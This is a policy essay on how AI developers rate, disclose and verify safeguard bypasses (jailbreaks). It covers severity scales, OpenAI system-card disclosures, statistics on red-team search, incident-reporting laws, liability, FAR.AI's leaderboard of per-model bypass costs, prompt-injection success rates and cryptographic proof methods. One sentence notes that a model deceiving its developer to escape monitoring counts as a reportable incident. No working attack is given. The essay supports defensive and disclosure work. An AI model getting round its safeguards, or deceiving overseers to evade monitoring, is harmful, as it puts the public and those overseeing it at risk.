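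The rating of the Fable 5 bypass would have depended heavily on how raters judged capability gain. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, which would make the bypass CJS-0 on the scale that Anthropic later helped write. An official who believed the technique would work on harder targets could have rated it much higher on the same scale. The scale would still have helped, because both sides would have known that they disagreed about capability gain.

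One remedy is to let the person who reported the bypass appeal its rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear such appeals, and Cattell and colleagues proposed a panel for flaws in general. An appeal is useful when a researcher thinks the rating is too low, but it doesn't help if the developer found the bypass itself, because nobody outside knows there is anything to appeal.

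Another option is to have someone other than the developer rate the severity. The US government's National Vulnerability Database has long published its own CVSS scores for software vulnerabilities next to those of vendors, and the two sometimes differ. The proposed clearinghouse for bypass reports could likewise publish its own ratings next to those of AI developers.

Some organisations already grade AI safeguards independently, though they grade whole models rather than individual bypasses. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably bypass each one's safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of what counts as serious and can be published without revealing how the attack works.

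The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a similar public tracker on 1 December, with 17 benchmarks. It says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It needs that policy because it also runs private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia. Few people have the skills to grade a serious bypass, and many of them work for the developers in some capacity, so requiring graders to disclose their clients is more realistic than forbidding them to have any.

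A more ambitious approach is to have the government set the severity levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that a handful of developers write their own standards with almost no oversight. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those used for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.

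Such examiners could see bypasses that a developer had found and never reported, which no appeals panel could. But the proposal's levels rate how dangerous a model is, so the examiners would still need something like the CJS scale to judge a particular bypass. The government also isn't a neutral grader if it has just ordered a model offline and has to defend the decision. It would be better for the developer and an outside grader to score each serious bypass independently and publish both results, especially when they disagree.

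### Is there an equivalent for biology?

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, and there seems to be no published equivalent for biology. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed papers on biological safety thresholds, evaluations and mitigations, but no scale for rating bypasses. Anthropic grades submissions to its biology bounty using an internal rubric.

The nearest thing is the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, says that it now covers chemical and biological threats, as well as illicit drugs, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

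JEF = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the bypass works on, M is the share of models, S is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is fidelity, or how fully the answers contain the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a bypass that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average fidelity of 80 percent, scores 6.95.

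JEF has no term for discoverability, so secrecy doesn't lower the score, but it also has no term for capability gain. A bypass that works on just one of those ten models and can't be adapted to other subjects, but draws out complete instructions for a biological weapon, scores 3.65 (V at 0.2, M at 0.1, S at 0 and F at 1). That is about half the score of 0DIN's example, which might involve nothing worse than copyright infringement. JEF measures how widely and fully a technique defeats safeguards, which is useful to a bounty programme sorting reports but would badly mislead a government that took it as a measure of danger.

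Anthropic's four axes could probably be adapted to biology, but capability gain would be much harder to score. An assessor can run attack code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen that way, so the score would depend on the judgement of a few specialists. Publishing a detailed rubric could also guide attackers, so only vetted graders could see it, which would make independent grading more important than it is for cyber.

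## What a public statement should contain, and what the law requires

A severity rating shows how bad a bypass is, but not whether a customer's model has it or whether the developer has blocked it. There seems to be no agreed form for the rest of a statement that a bypass exists. Developers mostly make these statements in a few sentences of a system card, the long report they publish with a new model, and the details vary from card to card.

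### What readers need to know

An informative statement would cover ten things:

- The models and versions affected. A hospital that uses a company's cheaper model needs to know whether a warning about the flagship applies to it.
- The type of harm, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons. Customers can then restrict the tasks that matter and leave the rest alone.
- Whether the bypass is narrow or universal. If it is universal in cybersecurity, customers can't rely on the safeguards for any hacking request.
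- Who found it, how long they took and what access they had. Ten hours by experts who could watch the classifier's decisions is a very different result from ten hours by a hobbyist with an ordinary account. Like a score for ease of discovery, the time taken is best left out until a block is working.
- Severity, with the date and the scale. It helps to add whether the developer has seen anyone use the bypass, and how far back it looked.
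- The state of the fix. The developer may have blocked the exact technique, close variants of it or neither, and readers need to know who tested the block.
- The remaining risk. A block on one technique is little comfort if the developer expects testers to find another next week.
- What the statement leaves out, and why. Otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate omission from something nobody checked.
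- Who holds the full report. If AISI has it, somebody outside the company could object to a misleading summary.
- The date of the next update. "We are working on a fix" becomes misleading if nobody ever revises it.

### Three OpenAI statements compared

OpenAI disclosed bypasses of its cyber safeguards in the system cards for three models in 2026. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that AISI had found a universal bypass after six hours of expert work. The bypass succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own. According to *Policy Pulse*, AISI described the same bypass in its own evaluation on 30 April and also reported six hours of work.

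OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal cyber bypasses in all of them, often within hours. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI describes bypasses that its own automated searches found. The table compares the information given in the passages on these bypasses.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
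|---|---|---|---|
| Model affected | Named | Unclear which of the three | Named |
| Harm | Malicious cyber requests | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Developing exploits |
| Breadth | Universal | Universal | Not stated |
| Finder and effort | AISI, six hours | AISI, often within hours | OpenAI; one part of its search used about 200,000 GPU-hours |
| Finder's access | Not stated | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier decisions | The model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies |
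| Severity | No rating | No rating, but the model appeared to keep its abilities | No rating |
| Fix | Several updates; AISI could not verify the final version | OpenAI "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific bypasses | Mitigations added, with testing still under way |
| Remaining risk | Not stated | AISI expects to find similar bypasses | Some universal bypasses are likely to exist for any such model |
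| Omissions explained | No | Yes, for the safeguards section as a whole | Not in this passage |
| Holder of the full report | OpenAI has an internal version | OpenAI has an internal safeguards report | Not stated in this passage |
| Next update | No date | No date | No date |

The GPT-5.6 statement is the most useful of the three. It discloses that an outside tester beat the safeguards every time and expects to do so again. It also describes the tester's unusual access, so that readers don't overestimate how easily a stranger could do the same, and gives the status of the fix as of launch.

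But OpenAI is unclear about whether the fix worked. Four private companies also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI states in the card that it mitigated all of their findings before launch. For AISI's bypasses, it states only that it "has worked to" do so. Customers can't tell whether this is loose drafting or whether some of AISI's bypasses still worked on launch day.

The GPT-5.5 statement has a different strength. OpenAI volunteered that nobody outside the company had confirmed its final fix, because the version AISI received had a configuration problem. If OpenAI had written only that it "subsequently made several updates", most readers would have assumed the updates worked.

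None of the three gives a date for the next update, although OpenAI does publish dated updates. It added a dated note on another kind of attack to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an update to the GPT-6 Luna card dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI could also use dated updates to record when an outside tester confirmed a fix.

A bigger problem is where developers disclose bypasses. The GPT-5.6 card opens with the six most important things to know. One of them is that safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release, and that OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported bypasses. AISI's success in every round appears only much later, in section 9.4.6. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 had the same problem. A developer that wants customers to act on a bypass should disclose it in the summary or in a separate notice.

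### What common wordings establish

"No universal jailbreak was found" is a statement about a search. How much it tells readers depends on the length of the search, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose that testers would find a universal bypass at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

exp(−λT)

which is about 5 percent when λT equals 3. So after T hours without success, readers can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3/T. After 3,000 fruitless hours, a rate of one bypass per 1,000 hours is still just about plausible. A hundred hobbyists could put in 1,000 hours over a weekend.

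In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version of its safety classifiers for about a week. Testers had already spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal bypass. Participants in the public test spent roughly 3,700 hours in total, and one found a universal bypass. The two versions differed, so this was not an exact repeat of the first test, but the result should not have been surprising, because the first test had not ruled out a universal bypass.

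The calculation also assumes that attackers have the same skill and access as the testers. Testers who can see classifier decisions probably search faster than attackers, which makes their failure more reassuring. Failure is less reassuring if the testers are tired, badly paid or new to the subject. A statement that gives only the number of hours omits the testers' skill, access and working conditions.

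The definition of a successful bypass matters as much as the hours of testing. Four private companies attacked Astra, and the card says they identified "no jailbreaks that met these criteria". To qualify, a bypass had to get the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model kept. For cyber bypasses it used ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A bypass that gave an attacker useful but inconsistent help might not have qualified. OpenAI's own searches found bypasses that drew out help with developing exploits. OpenAI reports both results, a few paragraphs apart, but quoting only the one from the private companies would give a false impression of the model.

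The GPT-5.5 card has a similar sentence about a separate set of outside tests: in the launch version, "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked". This leaves out bypasses that OpenAI didn't verify or didn't consider high-severity. It also doesn't cover AISI's universal bypass, which came from a different test described just above it.

Percentages need the same care. OpenAI used about 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching on GPT-5.6 and reports how the best universal bypass it found performed on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the bypass and 83.6 percent without it, so the bypass barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10 percent of the tasks at first and none after further mitigations.

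These few numbers are about the best evidence of severity in any of the cards, and readers learn nothing about the technique from them. They show how much an attacker could have done before the fix, and that the fix stopped this attack on these tasks. The zero applies only to that bypass, not to the ones AISI found or to variants devised later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber bypass tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests, and the figure seems to cover only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers around it. Readers also need to know how often repeated attempts succeed, which they can't work out from this figure alone. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 83 percent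 of the time. If Astra always refused the same 91.5 percent of requests, repeating a refused request would never work.

In its safety overview, OpenAI also describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". This comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't establish that Astra's safeguards are good enough for any particular use, since AISI had beaten the previous generation's cyber safeguards in every round.

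Some wordings make a model sound worse than it is. "Bypassed within hours," for example, omits that AISI could read the reasoning of the system judging its requests. An ordinary attacker can't, and would presumably need longer. Nobody has published how much longer, so AISI's time is best treated as a lower limit for equally skilled outsiders.

### How developers mark omissions

OpenAI says at the start of the GPT-5.6 safeguards section that the section is a public summary of a more detailed internal report, which includes information that could help attackers. It also says it is withholding four scenarios for new kinds of biological threat but has shown them to selected outside parties, whom it doesn't name. This is honest, but a reader can't tell where material is missing from the summary or how much. It might be one sentence about classifier thresholds or twenty pages about bypasses.

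Anthropic marks its omissions where they occur. In the risk report it published when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model, it uses footnotes to mark content redacted for public safety, and one numbered section on its protections contains only such a notice. Readers can count the gaps, and a regulator can ask about a specific one. The weakness is that nearly every gap has the same brief explanation, and one item in a list of changes to the company's protections is marked "[Redacted]" with no explanation.

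A better explanation would say what kind of material is missing and when the reason for withholding it might expire. OpenAI came close in the Astra card when it described software flaws the model had discovered. It withheld product names, configurations and the workings of the exploits because some systems might still be unpatched. A reader can infer that OpenAI could publish more after the patches are out. For a bypass, a developer could write "we are withholding the attack class until other developers have tested their models".

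Anthropic's report is also a good example of how to describe remaining risk. Anthropic says that many publicly known universal bypasses get past the refusals of most current models, unless classifiers like its own protect them. It calls its own models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and explains that this assumes an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A bypass that works briefly or makes the model less accurate would then be much less useful. Anthropic adds that if this assumption is wrong, it would still expect its safeguards to reduce the risk, but with less confidence. Readers who disagree about how much an amateur could learn in one afternoon can therefore adjust the conclusion.

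The report is less helpful about timing. Anthropic lists four things that determine how quickly it responds to a bypass, including whether the technique is public and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users, but it doesn't give a number of days for any of them.

### An example, and two ways to get it wrong

Here is how a developer might announce a bypass in an invented model called Heron 2, a few days after blocking it.

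> This is a safety notice for Heron 2, issued on 16 March. We will update it by 30 March. Until 12 March, a universal bypass affected Heron 2 and Heron 2 Mini, both in our app and in products built on them. It did not affect Heron 1. The bypass made the models help with most of the hacking requests that our safeguards should block, including requests to find unknown flaws in software. It did not work for biology or chemistry in our tests. An outside testing company reported it to us on 2 March. Two of its experts took about 30 hours to find it, and they could see our classifier's decisions, which ordinary users can't. We provisionally rate the bypass as high severity because the models lost almost none of their ability under it. We searched 90 days of logs and found nobody else using it, but some business customers don't let us keep logs, so we can't rule out misuse there. The testing company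 made 200 attempts against our new classifier, half of them reworded versions of the original, and the classifier stopped 196. We expect people to find similar bypasses. We are withholding the technique and the models' answers because both could help attackers. The testing company, the AI Security Institute and two other developers have the full report. We ask customers whose products let Heron 2 run code to require human approval until our next update.

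The notice is about 230 words long. In it, the developer discloses that 4 of 200 attempts got through and, for that reason, asks customers to keep a human involved. If the developer had published on 3 March, before it had a block, it should have left out the 30-hour figure and given only the affected models, the harm, the breadth of the bypass and the advice to customers.

A nervous company might publish this instead:

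> We recently learned of a potential issue that could affect some safety features in limited circumstances. We have acted quickly to strengthen our protections.

Every word of this statement could be defensible, but a customer can't act on it. It doesn't identify the model or the danger, and "acted quickly to strengthen" doesn't make clear whether the bypass still works. Both this statement and the longer notice keep the technique from attackers.

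A version of the statement could also give too much detail. It might name the attack class, explain how the testers found the technique, list the classifier's categories to show how thorough they are, or include screenshots of the model's answers as proof. Describing the 4 attempts that got through would do the most damage, because attackers would learn exactly where the new block is weak. A developer might add all of these details in a sincere effort to be open, but they wouldn't help customers protect themselves.

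### Whether the law requires a report

In most cases a developer doesn't have to tell anyone about a bypass that has harmed nobody. The new laws on advanced AI require companies to report incidents, and they mostly define an incident by its consequences.

| Law | Does it require a report of a harmless bypass? | Who receives incident reports | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services | From public documents: trade secrets, and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
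| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not as an incident, but a signatory may have to update its confidential model report | The European Commission's AI Office | Almost nothing from the AI Office; sensitive details from the public summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Apparently not | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a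 model if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This last category requires no injury, but it concerns the model's own behaviour. Bypassing a chatbot's safety training doesn't fit any of these categories until the harm occurs.

SB 53 can still affect what a developer says about a bypass. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment with each new model and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. A company that knew of an unfixed universal bypass for biological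 weapons would be taking a serious legal risk if it announced that its safeguards prevented such misuse, but might not be if it said nothing about the bypass.

The ban on misleading statements is probably weaker for cyber bypasses. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a criminal directs a bypassed model step by step may not qualify. The statute also excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Under California law, then, a developer can't treat its own model's dangerous answer as harmless merely because a rival's model would give the same one, a question the severity scales leave open.

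A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's footnotes about public safety are roughly what the law requires, but the unexplained "[Redacted]" does not meet that standard.

European law comes closest to requiring developers to report a bypass. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by results such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so the duty doesn't cover a bypass that has caused no harm. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

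But a signatory must also give the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds. The Code lists near misses among the possible reasons. If a developer justified releasing a model by the strength of its safeguards, and a tester then found a universal bypass, it would be hard to argue that nothing material had changed. The developer must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. So the AI Office might receive the full details of a bypass that European customers are never told about.

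The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, defined safety incidents more broadly than the final law does. It would have counted the critical failure of a technical control as a safety incident if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. A universal bypass for biological weapons could well have qualified. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, although New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Legislators who want governments to hear about serious bypasses before anyone uses them could reasonably start with the original wording.

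Under any such law, including Illinois's SB 315, the definition of an incident determines whether a bypass counts as one. The definition may require actual harm, or it may also cover a safeguard failure that causes none.

Software law uses a different trigger for reporting. Since 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report 14 days after a corrective measure is available. This requirement probably doesn't cover a bypass of a hosted chatbot. But use by attackers would be a sensible trigger for reporting bypasses too, because a developer often can't know whether a stranger who obtained dangerous instructions has hurt anyone with them.

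### Does a written record create liability?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence."

The fear has a real basis. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

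B < P × L

Suppose blocking a bypass would cost $2 million, and leaving it open creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company should pay for the block. Plaintiffs would normally struggle to prove how likely and how large the company believed the loss would be. An internal memo rating the bypass as critical would give them much of that proof.

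The same memo can help the company, though. If it shows that engineers received the report on Monday and had a tested block by Friday, it is evidence of reasonable care. The record is most dangerous to a company that understood the problem and did nothing, and in that case the inaction makes the company negligent.

Staying silent doesn't get rid of the evidence. If somebody hurt people with the bypass that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, the victims' lawyers could use his email to show that he had warned the company, and its automated reply would be a poor defence. Courts can also order a company to hand over its internal messages. Refusing to investigate is not much safer, because negligence also covers dangers that a company should have known about.

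In product cases, a seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a known danger. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product for this purpose. A developer would argue that the criminal who misused the chatbot caused the injury. That argument is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and developers have predicted such misuse in published reports for years.

Under Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the defendant took after the injury, so a company can fix a bypass after an attack without the fix counting as an admission. The rule doesn't cover what the company did or said before the attack. If the attack took place in June, a jury could hear about a statement from March that the bypass existed. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise the company to say as little as possible in March,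 but if the company said nothing and customers left a dangerous feature switched on, it would face those customers' claims as well.

For a known and serious bypass, a precise statement is probably safer than a vague or boastful one. A developer that has written "we expect people to find similar bypasses" is hard to accuse of misleading its customers when somebody finds one. The statement will not protect a developer that had an inexpensive fix and didn't use it.

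Legislators could reduce developers' fear of liability by limiting it, but this might also reduce their incentive to fix bypasses. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their models. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism.

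A narrower law could protect the disclosure while still letting plaintiffs sue over the developer's conduct. The United States already does this for air crashes. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for bypasses could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's good-faith notice to prove negligence, while letting them show that the developer knew about the bypass for six months and did nothing.

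## How outsiders can check a claim when the attack is withheld

A developer that withholds an attack also withholds most of the evidence for its claims about the attack. If it calls a bypass minor, outsiders can't try the technique on harder targets. If it says it has fixed the bypass, they can't test reworded prompts. If it says nobody found a bypass, they have only its description of the search.

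Outsiders can rely on independent testers who have seen the attack, or on cryptographic methods that confirm particular facts about a secret document or computation. Testers can answer many more questions about the claim, but outsiders have to trust them.

### Testers who can see the attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was evaluating developers' safeguards against misuse before February 2025, according to its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. OpenAI gave AISI privileged access for GPT-5.6. A developer can refuse a tester such access next time, so the tester has a reason to be tactful. FAR.AI needed no invitation to test seven models this summer because it worked through the ordinary interfaces that programmers use, although a developer could close the account of a tester who breaks its usage policy.

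It also matters who publishes the result, because a developer can quote a tester accurately and still leave out the worst result. AISI published its own account of the universal bypass it found in GPT-5.5, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic's description of it.

Private testers may want another contract from the company they are testing. Government institutes don't have that problem, but they often depend on developers' cooperation, and they answer to ministers who may want to attract AI companies. A reasonable arrangement would give the developer a fixed number of days to ask for the removal of details that help attackers, but no power to veto the finding.

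Even honest testers may disagree. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. A tester's verdict is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of attempts, who chose them and what counted as a success.

### How many attempts "over 99 percent" requires

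Suppose a tester wants to confirm Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. If the technique gets through with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a technique succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance that 299 attempts all fail is just under 5 percent. So about 300 failed attempts, with no successes, support a claimed block rate of at least 99 percent at 95 percent confidence. A hundred failed attempts support a block rate of only about 97 percent, and thirty support about 90 percent.

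The claim can survive a few successes, but the tester then needs a longer run:

| Attempts that got through | Total attempts needed to support "over 99 percent" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of the prompt and sends each one thirty times. If the classifier always blocks a given version or always lets it through, the 300 prompts count as only ten attempts. Even if all ten versions are blocked, the technique could still get through about a quarter of the time.

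Letting the developer choose the attempts creates a larger problem. Suppose attackers would use ten kinds of variation equally often, and the classifier always blocks nine of them but blocks the tenth only half the time. The real block rate is 95 percent. A developer that never tries the tenth kind could make 10,000 attempts, see them all blocked, and report 100 percent. This needn't be cheating, because engineers tend to test the variations they had in mind when they built the classifier, and it handles those best. An outside tester should therefore write the variations, and the developer shouldn't see them until it has finished the classifier.

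Even if a safeguard really does block 99 percent of attempts, that may not be enough against repeated attempts, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after repeated failures, so a tester should also check whether it does.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most detailed public attempt to compare models' safeguards without releasing working attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they assembled 1,500 attacks from techniques that were mostly public already. They made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.

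The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half were less technical but plainly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in any one subject.

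They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July. The results for the four leading models were:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal bypasses among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per bypass found | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
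| Estimated cost of a first bypass: chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The table contains two measures of cost. The average is FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks divided by the number of universal bypasses it found, so it falls if many of those bypasses are near-copies. The estimates by subject are for a hypothetical attacker who tries one attack at a time, screens each cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works. These estimates also correct for near-copies.

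FAR.AI's ranking of the models is much more robust than its cost figures, since the ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, but the full report's estimate is $206. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The full report doesn't support this. Its $58 figure is for an attack that is universal in at least one subject, and FAR.AI found no universal biology bypass for Grok 4.5.

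The zeros cover only attacks drawn from FAR.AI's pool of techniques. The $14,200 figure, which comes from the same kind of arithmetic as the 300 attempts, is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal bypass by searching that pool. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt each attempt to the model's last answer, because Timm and colleagues left out such methods as too expensive to run at this scale. AISI, which had privileged access and could adapt its attacks, beat GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, so a customer who saw only the leaderboard would think GPT-5.6 Sol safer than it is.

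FAR.AI used three AI graders to decide whether each answer was harmful, and compared them with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of the successful bypasses. A tester with graders like these would need about 390 clean attempts, rather than 299, to support a block rate of over 99 percent. The human-checked sample contained no successful bypasses of the Anthropic and OpenAI models it covered, so the graders' miss rate on the best-defended models is unknown. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the results are better evidence of how easily the safeguards fail than of how much an attacker would gain.

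In the public version, Timm and colleagues give the counts, costs, error rates and general types of technique, with a few abridged answers, but withhold the details that would let a reader reproduce the successful attacks. Before publication, they sent the full version to the leading AI companies so that the companies could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version quotes no replies from the developers. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version, so a sceptical institute could rerun the attacks. FAR.AI says it also held some attacks back from the test.

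Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December, compares models on a wider range of problems. According to iAfrica, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Within 15 attacks, the hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Nvidia helped build 12 of Gray Swan's benchmarks, so its model's poor result is some evidence that the company didn't control the findings.

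### Sealing a report with a hash

A developer can also use a hash function to make later changes to a secret report detectable. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Anyone with the file can compute the string, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or find a second file with the same string.

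To seal a report on a bypass:

1. The developer writes the full report, including the prompts, the success rates and what it knew at the time.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, so that nobody can guess the contents and confirm the guess by hashing it.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it somewhere it can't later alter, or sends it to several outsiders.
4. Months later, it gives a reviewer the file, including the random number.
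5. The reviewer computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the file's hash matches the published one, the file existed by the day the hash became public and nobody has changed it since. The match doesn't prove that the attack works, or that anything else in the file is true. A developer could also publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal whichever report suited it, so it should number its hashes and account for all of them.

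Anthropic already does this for flaws it finds in other people's software. It publishes a list with one hash per finding and adds details as each finding moves through disclosure, so outsiders can see how many findings it hasn't yet explained. But Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that this can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only of the day when someone outside the company first saw the hash.

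In June, Anthropic wasn't certain that the report it had reviewed was the one behind the government's order. The two sides could have checked this small point by comparing hashes of their copies, without exchanging the documents. A match would have settled the question, though a mismatch might have meant only that someone had saved the file in a different format.

### Proving a flaw without revealing it

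A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof convinces a reader that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but the reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

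For a software flaw, the secret input is the attack. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool that takes a program's public code and a secret attack, and simulates the program step by step. The simulation sets a marker if the flaw occurs, for example if the program reads memory it shouldn't. The proof shows that the simulation ran correctly and ended with the marker on. The researchers used the tool to prove that real flaws existed in old versions of three programs, including Heartbleed, a notorious leak in the encryption software OpenSSL. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar use for blockchains, where a researcher could prove to a bug bounty program that a secret series of transactions drains an account.

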